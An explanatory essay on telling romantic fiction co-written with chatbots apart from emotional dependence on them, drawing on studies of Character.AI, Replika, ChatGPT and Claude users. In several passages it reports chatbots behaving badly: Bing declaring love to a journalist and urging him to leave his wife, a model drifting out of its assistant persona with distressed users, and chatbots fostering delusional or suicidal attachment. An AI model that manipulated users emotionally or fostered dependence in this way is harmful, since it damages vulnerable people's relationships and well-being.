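# Telling romantic fiction apart from emotional dependence on an AI assistant

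## The two situations and why they are hard to tell apart

People write love stories with AI chatbots, and some people come to depend on a chatbot emotionally. The love stories include prose that a user drafts with the model's help and roleplay, in which the user and the model take turns speaking as characters. Emotional dependence means that a person's habit of turning to the chatbot for comfort has become compulsive or exclusive, or has started to damage their judgement. Both situations can produce the same text. A company that wants its assistant to help novelists and to notice when a user is in trouble has to tell the two apart, usually from the conversation alone.

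Take the line "I love you, don't leave me tonight", and four invented conversations in which a user types it.

- A novelist has pasted in two chapters and wants help with the end of the third. Helen is at the door with her coat on, and the line is Peter's. The novelist asks whether it is too much. The model suggests cutting the first half, and the novelist tries a version in which Peter keeps quiet and hides her car keys.
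- For seven months a user has played an innkeeper who is hiding a deserter in her attic. The model plays the deserter, Joss. Tonight the innkeeper speaks the line, Joss puts his boots back under the bed, and the user adds in brackets that work was horrible again and that these scenes are the only thing that gets her to sleep.
- A man who mostly asks the assistant about recipes has been talking to it since six o'clock. There is no scene and nobody has a made-up name. He writes that he cancelled on his sister again because he would rather be here, and then he writes the line.
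- Someone has just had a spreadsheet formula fixed at eleven at night. They type the line, add a laughing face, and paste in the next broken formula.

Telling these situations apart involves two questions. The first is whether the user and the model share an understanding that the words belong to a story and not to the user's own life, which we call a fictional frame. The second is whether the user depends on the assistant. Asking only whether the user is roleplaying or serious conflates the two, because the answer to one doesn't settle the other.

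| | User does not depend on the assistant | User depends on the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words belong to a story | The novelist | The innkeeper's player |
| User speaks as themselves | The spreadsheet joker | The man who cancelled on his sister |

The table's entry for the user who plays the innkeeper assumes that what she says about her sleep is true. The joke is a poor fit for its box because the user doesn't mean the line and it isn't part of a story. The same box also includes people who do mean it, such as someone who sincerely tells an assistant they love it, then closes the laptop and goes out with friends.

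Asking whether a conversation is roleplay or serious misclassifies the innkeeper's player. A detector would miss her if it cleared every conversation with characters in it, but treating every "don't leave me" as distress would flag both her and the novelist.

People like her exist. Character.AI is a service where users talk with characters that other users have often made, and some of those users discuss the habit on Reddit. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), one of them describes roleplaying situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, because in a chat nobody can get hurt. Posters in *Technically Love* (2026) had built ideal partners or parents to fill needs that their lives left unmet, and some wanted to know how to stop using the site to cope. (Live roleplayers call it "bleed" when feelings pass between player and character.)

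Romantic fiction and emotional dependence also overlap in chat logs. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and the companion app Replika. They set aside 41 of 155 transcripts as pure storytelling because a character's lines need not reflect the user's state of mind, but there was still fiction in the other 114. One woman treated a persona named Alaric as her romantic partner. In the story, Alaric would make her tea, and over the tea she would ask why she kept feeling so bad, which reads like a question about her real feelings. Another participant played out a fictional breakup with an ex named Jennifer, and the researchers found signs of harm in that conversation too.

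These cases don't show how common either situation is, because Reddit posters write when something is on their mind, and people who hand over their chat logs are probably unusual too. But a few real cases are enough to show that evidence of fiction is not evidence against dependence. Signs of dependence don't rule out ordinary fiction either, since the man who cancelled on his sister could open a new chat tomorrow and draft an ordinary short story.

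### How a chatbot plays a character

A language model continues text. Developers turn one into a chatbot by formatting the text as a dialogue, in which the user writes one turn and the model writes the reply of a character called the Assistant. According to Anthropic, the user is in an important sense talking to that character, "in an AI-generated story", and not to the AI itself. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters by training on large amounts of text, and that later training draws out and refines the Assistant.

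A persona, such as Joss, is a named character that the model plays, whether the user, another user or a company set it up. The same model writes Joss's lines and the Assistant's, in both cases by working out what such a character would say. So the user playing the innkeeper is writing her story with the same model she may be attached to. Her remark in brackets is what roleplayers call an out-of-character message (often marked "OOC"). It isn't obvious whether she is addressing Joss, a co-writer or the Assistant, because the same model replies as all three.

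There is some evidence that a model can drift away from its Assistant character even outside fiction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, and measured them along a direction that tracks how Assistant-like its current character is. Anthropic's summary of the work places consultants and analysts at one end of that direction and ghosts and hermits at the other. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long, with the model Qwen 3 32B answering. Qwen stayed within the Assistant's range when the job was writing or coding, but drifted far outside it when the simulated user was working through emotional problems. If that holds generally, the novelist gets a steady Assistant, while the man who cancelled on his sister may be talking to a less stable character, even though his conversation involves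 no fiction. It may not hold for current assistants, because the users were simulated and the model is now old.

A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, which makes the two situations harder to tell apart. Products get round this by saving earlier chats, or notes about them, and feeding them back in as text. This lets the user return to the same Joss for seven months without explaining the attic again every evening. It is also the only way the model can detect that tonight's scene is one of two hundred. Without the saved text, the innkeeper's conversation looks much like a writer's practice dialogue up to the bracket.

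### Assistants and companion apps

Replika is a companion app, built for sustained social and emotional conversation. Researchers usually count Character.AI in the same group. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, which people use mostly for work and information, though some users deliberately steer them into relationships. This difference affects how much we can infer from a user's declaration of love. Romance is close to the default on Character.AI, where only 5% of the popular character descriptions in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* set out a non-intimate relationship. A user who turns romantic there may just be going along with the character they picked. On a general assistant, the user usually has to introduce the romance, either as an author writing fiction or as themselves.

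Relationships, companionship and roleplay make up a small part of what people use general assistants for. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from 2025, in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, compared with 23.9% for writing of every kind. In Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5% of conversations.

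Surveys that count people rather than messages give much higher figures, which vary widely with the wording. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Among US adults in February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 4% used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The figure of 27% of US adult internet users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) includes anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves. Only 9% of that group, or about 2.4% of adult internet users, had used one for romantic chat, a phrase that could cover both the innkeeper's player and the man with the sister.

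### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as how much someone turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation. They do not treat it as a problem in itself. Emotional overreliance, or emotional dependence, is reliance that becomes "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing". A person might struggle to stop using the AI, manage their feelings mainly through it, leave important judgements to it, or start putting it ahead of other people.

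Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the person's relationship with the AI. One participant told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it replied by asking his name. His distress at that reply is relational harm under this definition, but his heartbreak over the marriage is not, because it didn't arise from his relationship with the AI.

Overreliance concerns how a person uses the AI, harm concerns what results from that use, and either can occur without the other. Of the 114 transcripts, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour from the researchers' list of overreliance-related behaviours, and 10.5% contained observable harm. The 63.2% does not measure how many users were dependent, because the list includes behaviours as minor as sharing details of one's private life, and Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour on it establishes dependence.

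One reason not to count attachment as harm, or even as overreliance, is that there is no natural place to draw the line. When people use AI to make decisions, overreliance fairly clearly means accepting a wrong output. Being comforted has no equivalent of a wrong answer, so a limit on intensity would require someone to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by looking at the character of the reliance instead.

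Other sources draw roughly the same distinction. The guidelines in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) separate healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. (OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which is a looser condition than dependence.) *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, defines dependence by what has become secondary to the chatbot, not simply by how often someone uses it. Hours of use are a poor guide because the same amount can go with casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in coping, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out for older people.

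The word "attachment" may be too strong. Psychologists use it for a bond in which a person wants to stay close to a figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots and found that the studies did not show attachment in this sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Going to a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder. Problematic use involves losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite real damage.

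People who feel affection for a chatbot can still be hurt when a company shuts it down or a server fails. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief and trouble sleeping. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. The worst allegations, such as those in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, also begin with deep attachment to a persona. That seems a good reason to treat attachment as a possible risk factor, which is a weaker claim than calling it an injury.

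By these definitions the innkeeper's player relies on her chatbot. It is harder to say whether she overrelies on it. Her remark that nothing else gets her to sleep matches one of the signs, managing feelings mainly through the AI, but people exaggerate after a bad day at work. Her evenings with Joss are fairly similar to rereading a favourite novel in bed if she could skip a week without much trouble, but not if she has stopped answering the phone after nine. The man with the sister is easier to judge because he has said what he is giving up, though a couple of cancelled visits is weak evidence too.

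## How people mix storytelling with attachment

Romance on Character.AI looks a lot like genre fiction, at least in how people set it up. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected about 5.8 million character descriptions from the site between April and August 2025. Creators write these descriptions to tell the model who the character is and how the scene opens. The paper closely analysed 2,468 of them, 1,468 from the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random. It found an intimate relationship with the user in 63% of the popular descriptions and 51% of the random ones. Many use familiar romance plots, such as the user owing money to the mafia or working as the assistant of a pop star who is now a CEO.

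*Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, NYU Tandon's own account of the research, quotes the project's co-leader Julia Kieserman, who thinks the chatbots generally resemble fan fiction more than a replacement for companionship. Some of the 2,078 Reddit posts the team read support her view. Posters wrote about getting past writer's block and enjoying a co-writer whose next line they couldn't predict. One complained about the pacing, as a reader might about a novel, because a character had proposed marriage after a single compliment when the poster had wanted it to fall in love more slowly.

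Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, reached a similar conclusion after studying 22,374 discussions on Character.AI's main Reddit forum. They describe users as both performers and directors. The innkeeper's player would be doing both if she spoke her line and then changed Joss's reply because it didn't sound like him. But they also list emotional attachment among the outcomes users report, so directing a character evidently doesn't stop people from getting attached to it.

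The main weakness of the fan-fiction argument is that a description shows what the creator wanted, not what happened in the chats. Someone could open a mafia scene and spend three hours talking about their divorce. The descriptions do show that some clinginess comes from the script, so a character who begs the user to stay may just be following instructions. In 18% of the popular descriptions, the creator wrote in a jealous or obsessive attachment, often the character's attachment to the user.

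Some people on the same site are also in trouble. The researchers gathered 830 posts about "addiction", the posters' own word. Several posters shared screenshots showing around 19 hours of use a day or more, and one had skipped classes to chat. Another had averaged almost seven hours a day in the hope of feeling less lonely, and felt lonelier. One was grateful, because the site had drawn them away from addictions that did real damage. We can't tell from these posts how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for them by keyword and took some from a small forum devoted to the subject. But good fiction was part of the problem for one poster, who said it was hard to stop because the characters treated them as they had always wanted in their fantasies.

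### People who call it a relationship

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their AI partners. Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, took its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and had a language model label each one. In 10.2% of posts the relationship had begun unintentionally, while in 6.5% the user had gone looking for one. Those figures leave out more than four-fifths of the posts, most of which probably don't mention how things began, so the claim that these relationships usually start by accident is fairly weak. Still, members describe falling for a chatbot while they were working with it on something creative or solving a problem. The novelist and the man who cancelled on his sister could be the same person a year apart.

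Most of these members weren't using companion apps. ChatGPT relationships came up in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, although Replika's users have their own forum. About 9.5% of posts acknowledged emotional dependency and 4.3% described avoiding real relationships, while 71.0% reported no negative effects. These percentages describe the top posts in a supportive forum, not people with AI partners in general. Top posts are the ones members liked, and unhappy people may post less or leave. The labels are also rough. When the researchers repeated the labelling with a second model, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.52 on questions that allowed one answer.

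People can keep telling stories with an AI after they start saying they are in a relationship with it. One member held what they described as a little roleplay wedding in ChatGPT and wears physical rings for two AI partners. The wedding alone would look like a scene between characters, but the rings suggest it meant more than that.

### What users say and what their chats show

Forum posts come from people who chose to write about their AI partners. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of these, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. The survey and chats provided three measures of companionship, which gave very different results.

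| Measure | What counted as companionship | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose | Choosing it over entertainment, productivity or curiosity | 11.8% of respondents |
| Description of the relationship | Using words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% of respondents |
| Donated chats | At least one session that a model classified as companionship | 92.9% of donors |

Much of the gap between the three measures comes from how they work, so it doesn't show that most users are attached and won't admit it. The first question allowed only one answer, and a person who is mostly there for fun can still call a character a friend. The third measure needed just one companion-like session, and donors gave about 20 sessions each on average. A love story could also be labelled companion-like without any real attachment. Zhang and colleagues had one model summarise each session and another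 classify the summary, and they acknowledge that companion-like talk in roleplay can be part of the fiction. Human checkers agreed with 93% of the classifications, but they were checking whether the labels fitted the content, not whether the user meant it.

The 92.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with another in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues report that 47.8% of people whose main purpose was something other than companionship had at least one companionship session. Both figures can be right only if about 86% of donors named companionship as their main purpose, which seems unlikely when 11.8% of the whole sample did. So the chats probably contain more companionship than people's stated purposes suggest, but it isn't clear how much more.

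The overlap between comfort and romance is easier to establish. Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of sessions and romantic roleplay in 68.0%, so at least 48% of sessions must have contained both. Some of that support may have gone to a fictional character with fictional troubles. Some of it clearly didn't. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad", and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". (A model paraphrased the examples for privacy, so "pretend" may not be the user's word.)

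People's stated purpose does seem to matter. Companionship was linked to lower well-being on all three measures of companionship, but the link was clearly stronger among heavier users only on the first, the purpose people stated. One explanation is that researchers learn something from people saying they came for company that they can't see in the content of the chats. We can't tell from a single survey whether companionship chats make people unhappy or unhappy people seek them out.

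### When feelings cross over

Live roleplayers have long had to deal with bleed, the feelings that outlast a game. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg point out in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) that bleed can be pleasant if the game was. Live games have safety protocols for unpleasant bleed, and novels and films have conventions that mark where the fiction starts and stops. Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots don't have such conventions yet.

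One example from Roine and colleagues is a two-hour conversation in February 2023 between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love and told Roose to leave his wife. Roose got the ordinary search assistant back by asking for help buying a rake, but came away deeply unsettled. Roine and colleagues can't say whether Roose thought of the conversation as roleplay, and in most of their other cases the users didn't. That stretches the idea of bleed quite far, because if someone never thought they were playing, there was no game for the feelings to spill out of.

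*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the study of teenagers, has clearer cases. Its researchers started with 895,600 Reddit posts, kept those with keywords about matters such as attachment and overuse, and had a model pick out the ones that teenagers had probably written. That left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The ages are guesses based on clues such as exams and parents, but the guesses are fairly good. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts that the model labelled as teenage were correct, though it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. Because the researchers selected posts for signs of trouble, the results describe what overreliance is like but don't show how many teenagers have it.

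Some posters noticed their characters changing them. One was starting to resemble the characters they played more than they were comfortable with, which the researchers call identity bleed. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Feelings also passed from life into the story. One poster found it easier to describe their panic through a scene than to explain it to someone directly.

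Bleed can help or harm people. Practising romantic conversations with an AI gave one poster the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. Bleed is evidence that a story has affected someone, but it isn't enough to tell whether they have come to depend on it.

### From directing a character to loving one

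Bleed can be brief. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, looked at longer relationships by interviewing 30 people with ongoing romantic or intimate bonds with an AI. They found most of them on the Chinese social platform rednote, and nearly all were women. Participants typically began by keeping a clear line between the AI and reality, and their sense that it was authentic grew from there. Pang and colleagues describe three kinds of authenticity:

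- Interactive authenticity comes from routine. One participant sent his AI partner pictures of his lunch and asked what it was having.
- Experiential authenticity comes from a match with the user's own past. One woman asked her AI a question she had once put to someone she loved, and it gave the same answer.
- Existential authenticity concerns whether the partner exists in any sense that matters. Some participants said it was only code, while others said it existed in the world they had built with it through language.

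Participants often changed how much they controlled the AI. One at first directed it like an actor, rewriting any reply that didn't follow the storyline. But as participants grew attached, some became uncomfortable with having that much power. Six emptied their prompts so that the AI could be "independent", including one for whom giving instructions felt like bullying.

By the time of the interviews, 14 of the 30 participants said the relationship had moved from virtual to real or was both at once, four called it simply real, and 12 called it virtual. Time seems to make a difference, since only one of the 11 participants with more than ten months' experience still called the relationship purely virtual, compared with 11 of the other 19.

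That pattern could also arise because people who were only playing get bored and leave, so that those who remain after a year are mostly attached. Pang and colleagues didn't follow anyone from the start, and they included only people who already had a relationship and had posted about it repeatedly. Their study shows that fiction can gradually turn into a relationship, but not how often it does.

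Some people also use fiction to protect a relationship with an AI. When one study participant's AI lost access to their earlier conversations, she explained it as amnesia from a car crash they had roleplayed, so that she wouldn't have to admit the technical cause. Another modelled her AI on a real crush and wrote into its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked to be his girlfriend, he said no as instructed, and she felt rejected again. A reader of either chat might wrongly take the plot as a sign of emotional distance.

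Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and treated attachment as a factor that could make such distortion worse. To protect privacy, the researchers used a tool that groups similar conversations and summarises each group. One summary reportedly describes severely attached users who mostly called the relationship "real" and not roleplay. Because this is a machine-written summary of a single group, it isn't an estimate of how many attached users think this way. Most of the attachment was reportedly to the AI itself rather than to personas that users had constructed.

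If that is right, someone like the man who cancelled on his sister is a more typical case on Claude than the innkeeper's player. But it can be hard to separate an AI from its persona. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that her companion has to choose in every interaction between being Claude, the assistant, and Aiden, her husband. Summaries can also leave it unclear whether people are playing. Users in another cluster in *Who's in Charge?* called the AI "Master" or "daddy" and asked its permission for basic decisions. That sounds like erotic roleplay, but the decisions extended to money and physical safety.

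### Is it make-believe?

Many of these users have strong feelings about the chatbot even though they know it isn't a person. Readers of novels can feel strongly about characters in the same way. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in 1990 that people engage with fiction much as children play make-believe. A novel is a prop that directs readers to imagine certain things, like a cup used as a stethoscope in a game of doctors. Someone watching a horror film about snakes can feel something very like fear without believing there are snakes in the room.

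In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues treat a chatbot's text as a prop for make-believe, and the user imagines that a real person wrote it. Unlike a novel, a chatbot responds to the user. For example, a woman called Ayrin set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo and made him possessive and protective. ChatGPT then added that Leo had two other lovers, which became part of the story. Ayrin said she didn't believe Leo was real, but that his effects on her life were.

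This view has the advantage of explaining users' feelings without calling users deluded, but it doesn't imply that users are safe. Voinea and colleagues point to the suicides reported among young men after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774. They hold AI companies morally responsible for foreseeable harms, partly because the companies design chatbots in ways that blur fiction and reality.

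*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* argues that companion chatbots differ from both fictional characters and early chatbots. A character in a book can have a rich personality but can't reply to a particular reader. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist, could reply but had no lasting history with anyone. Companion chatbots combine replies, memory and a recognisable personality, which together create what the paper calls perceived reciprocity, the feeling that someone is responding to you. The paper concludes that the result is a distinctive "relationship-like form", without claiming that the AI feels anything.

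An AI's replies don't seem enough to rule out make-believe, since improvising actors also reply to each other and everyone knows they are playing. The make-believe view is harder to defend when people act on the story in their own lives, as the member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI does by wearing the rings every day, unlike the person watching the film, who stays in their seat. This may only be a difference of degree, since *Werther* apparently changed what some of its readers did too.

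A person can pretend that someone is listening while everything they say about themselves is true, as Ayrin did when she told Leo real facts about her life. The user playing the innkeeper is pretending that there is a deserter in the attic, but means it when saying that work was horrible. So Voinea and colleagues could be right that all chatbot romance involves make-believe, and many users would still be talking about their own lives.

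The review that Dolan reported doubted that these bonds are attachment or addiction in the strict sense, and the research on real users doesn't overturn it. "Addiction" in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* is the posters' own word for their habits, and "dependency" in *My Boyfriend is AI* is a label that a language model gave to posts. But someone can have a serious problem without meeting the definition of an addiction, as the student who skipped classes to talk to a chatbot probably did.

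## Signs in the conversation and over time

A chat log doesn't record what a user means or how badly they need the assistant, so readers have to infer both from signs. Most signs help answer only one of these questions. For example, a user who narrates in the third person is probably writing a story, but the narration is hardly any evidence about whether they could stop using the assistant.

### Signs that the user is writing a story

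Nguyen and colleagues describe storytelling as users taking on fictional personas, narrating events in the third person, or speaking for other characters to move a plot along. These habits put some distance between the user and the words. For example, a user who writes that an innkeeper bolts the door while a sergeant counts the plates on her table is evidently not describing real events from their own evening. The sergeant is especially good evidence of fiction, because people who are speaking for themselves don't usually speak for someone else as well.

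Stage directions are stronger evidence on a general assistant, which doesn't normally supply them, than on Character.AI, where a user may arrive in the middle of a scene. One popular description quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* has a pop star smirking at the user between asterisks. Someone who replies with asterisks may only be following the format.

Knowing that a user chose a famous fictional character also does not show how the user feels about him. In the same study, 39% of the popular descriptions and 57% of the random ones included a character from an existing fictional world, often a video game or an anime series. One Reddit poster called the site a "whole private world" for talking to favourite characters and celebrity crushes.

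Plot instructions and character sheets look like an author's work. *ORIBA* (2025), a paper on a roleplay chatbot for artists who invent characters, reprints one artist's instructions for a robot called NOMAD ZERO. They are hard to mistake for someone talking to a partner, because they give the robot a birthday (11 August 2999), a mission to find a planet for other robots, and a drunk mode for when it has been drinking gasoline. The artist also sets the format of every reply and tells the model that it is not an AI assistant.

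But people write files about AI partners too. One summary in the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues describes users who kept "memory files" or relationship protocols, which gave the AI a name, an anniversary and a shared history with the user. Such a file can look much like a character sheet, with a couple's anniversary in place of a robot's birthday. The file's subject is a better clue. NOMAD ZERO's sheet is mostly about a robot, while a partner's file is mostly about the user and the AI. This clue isn't fully reliable either, because the artist's format makes the robot give its impression of the artist in every reply.

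Requests to revise are probably the best sign of fiction. A novelist who asks whether a character's line is too much is treating it as text, while a person who wants the assistant to stay the night rarely asks for a tighter version. But some of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed rewrote their AI partners' replies, and a poster in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* edited a character's messages because the character kept making unwanted advances. An edit meant to fix a chapter's pacing therefore suggests fiction more strongly than one meant to change how an AI partner behaves.

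Mentioning an editor's deadline or a plan to post the next chapter suggests that the user is writing for other readers. The absence of such remarks is little evidence of dependence, because many roleplayers write only for themselves.

Out-of-character messages are good evidence of fiction because they show that the user can step outside the story. Users may also talk about their own lives in these messages, as the innkeeper's player does in her brackets. A detector that treated her brackets only as a sign of fiction would miss the best evidence about her, which is what she wrote inside them.

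Some users never add the brackets, like the poster who found it easier to describe their panic through a scene. A detector would then have to find the user's real feelings in a character's lines.

### Signs that the user depends on the assistant

The fullest list of these signs is the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, by Nguyen and colleagues. They started with about 600 candidate papers on overreliance, kept 44, and sorted the behaviours in them into 14 types. They also listed 35 harms from another 69 papers. Twenty of these harms, such as sadness or lost confidence, affect the individual. Ten affect a relationship with the AI or another person, and five affect someone's wider social life.

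They then applied both lists to their 114 transcripts, which came from 110 adults. Three to five coders labelled each transcript turn by turn, reading each message in context, and kept a label only if most of them agreed on it. Even before discussing their differences, the coders agreed fairly well for a subject this hard to judge. Their median agreement on the 14 behaviours was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

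| Behaviour by the user | Transcripts (of 114) | Times coded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 457 |
| Shares their private life | 35 | 608 |
| Trusts its advice on personal matters | 22 | 201 |
| Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 16 | 178 |
| Gives it authority over feelings or important personal judgements | 13 | 87 |
| Picks up emotions from its words or behaviour | 9 | 32 |
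| Gets upset when it departs from its expected role | 8 | 42 |
| Feels hurt or rejected after a conflict with it | 6 | 24 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 | 16 |
| Feels less need for other people | 5 | 5 |
| Feels less lonely because it fills a gap | 4 | 7 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 3 | 26 |
| Fears losing it, or fears that it will change | 2 | 27 |
| Keeps returning after trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

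At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts, with a median of four turns each, but in only 9.8% of all 12,726 user turns. A system that reacted to any single behaviour would therefore flag most of the people in this sample, usually because of a handful of messages.

Five transcripts contained 60.7% of all coded turns. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety systems should look for recurring and compounding patterns, which seems right, but a raw count of coded turns could mislead here. The median donor contributed 47 turns and the average donor 439, so a few histories were very long, and their length may explain some of the concentration. By share rather than count, 11 transcripts had codes on at least half of the user's turns.

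The table also shows that the most alarming signs are rare. Five transcripts contained a claim that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, and two contained fear of losing it.

Harm appeared in only 12 transcripts, and 13 of the 35 listed harms never appeared. Negative emotions were the most common harm, with 37 of the 117 instances. "Dependency" came second with 19, even though the taxonomy was designed to keep reliance separate from its consequences. Relying on the AI for comfort coincided with a harm 25 times, and in 11 of those cases the harm was dependency. Much of that overlap nearly counts the same thing twice, so it is weak evidence that the behaviours lead to anything worse.

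### The user who asked about life as a spy

Treating the AI as a genuine companion was the most widespread behaviour and is the easiest to confuse with fiction. Nguyen and colleagues' definition covers affection for the AI, concern for it, and attributing experiences or emotions to it, but excludes "casual politeness or clearly bounded roleplay". One of their examples is a user who asked the AI for a story about its "life as a spy" and offered to listen to its "experiences".

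A user who asks an AI character about its life and offers to listen could easily be starting a scene. If the character was a spy, a question about its life as a spy fits the role and isn't a sign of attachment. The offer to listen sounds a little more like friendship, though a good scene partner might make the same offer.

The coders read the surrounding messages, so they may have had reasons that the short example leaves out. It would matter who brought up spying, and whether the user went on to talk about their own loneliness or just wanted to know what happened at the border. From the example alone, fiction seems at least as likely as companionship.

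Because of the word "clearly", the definition excludes roleplay only when its boundaries are obvious, and someone who enjoys being immersed in a story has little reason to keep marking them. So the 58 transcripts may include some people who were only playing. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this behaviour is hard to distinguish from ordinary social language, and their automatic detectors also had trouble identifying it. The researchers suggest giving it more weight when it recurs alongside dependence, exclusivity or distress.

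### How the stronger signs can mislead

Claims of exclusivity sound serious, but they are also common in romantic fiction. On Sharma and colleagues' attachment scale, "you understand me better than anyone" is an example of moderate attachment and "I don't know who I am without you" is an example of severe attachment. A character in a love story could say either, and a user playing opposite one of Character.AI's obsessive characters may well reply with similar lines.

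A claim is more worrying when it compares the AI with particular people in the user's life, such as a sister. Even then, it helps to know whether the sister is real or a character in the fiction.

The reverse mistake is to overlook dependence in someone who never makes such claims in their own voice. One poster in the study of teenagers said that maternal characters gave them a feeling of care that made them genuinely happy. The log might show only a mother tucking in a child. A user could return to that scene every night, and depend on it, without ever mentioning the AI.

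Giving the AI authority can be hard to tell apart from asking it for advice. The clearer cases involve very small or very large decisions. One summary from the Claude study describes users who consulted the AI before almost every action, asking questions like "should I shower or eat first". A participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study told a chatbot called Gackt that she would hold it responsible if her relationship ended badly.

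Fiction writers also ask the assistant to make decisions, but usually for their characters. "Should I leave him?" could come from a woman in a bad marriage or from someone drafting a first-person novel about one. The range of questions helps tell the two apart, because a story seldom requires advice about the user's own rent, their boss and what to have for lunch.

Submissive language is poor evidence of real deference. Among the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged because users called the AI "Master", 15 to 20 involved comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in code or in the AI's replies. Their classifier also flagged users who made the AI call *them* master, the opposite of what it was meant to catch.

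Someone who dismisses human support may prefer the AI, or may have little other support. When a chatbot encouraged one of Nguyen and colleagues' participants to see a therapist, she told it she couldn't afford one, so she wasn't necessarily choosing the AI over people. In the Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most users had some human support with gaps, and about a quarter had support that was absent, estranged or rejected. Users in these very different situations may say similar things about having nobody there.

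Distress when the AI is unavailable has better support as a sign of a bond. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people in China who used AI for emotional reasons, and 33 described negative reactions to losing access or to the AI losing its memory. The researchers then built a questionnaire from the interviews and tested it in a survey, where separation anxiety emerged as one of four components of the bond. However, some of the distress was hypothetical, because the interviewers asked people how they would feel if their whole chat history were erased. The questionnaire also measures how strong a bond is, not whether it does damage.

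In a conversation, this distress often shows up as worry about message limits or losing a chat. A novelist who hits the limit halfway through a chapter may also be furious, so it matters more what the person thinks they have lost. The novelist mostly wants the chapter back, while the people Chen and colleagues interviewed feared losing a shared history and a sense of familiarity.

Anger at the AI for breaking its role is similarly ambiguous. The innkeeper's player might complain that Joss would never say "certainly, I can help with that", which is a reasonable note on dialogue. The man who told Replika about his wife's affair demanded that it "pretend" to be human for once. He was talking about his actual marriage, so a keyword search for "pretend" would wrongly classify his conversation as fiction.

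Long hours are a poor sign of dependence in writers too, since a novelist may work with the assistant every night until two. In Chen and colleagues' survey, the strength of the bond correlated more strongly with the share of emotional conversation (0.44) than with daily time (0.27). That share is a useful sign in someone who mostly uses the assistant for spreadsheets, but much less useful in a romance writer, whose conversations are emotional because the book is.

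Belief that the AI is conscious is another sign to take seriously. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 users who had fallen into delusional thinking with a chatbot. All 19 expressed romantic interest in it and treated it as sentient. But stories about conscious machines are also common. Roine and colleagues point out that Kevin Roose gave Bing the familiar story of an AI that becomes too powerful and destroys humanity.

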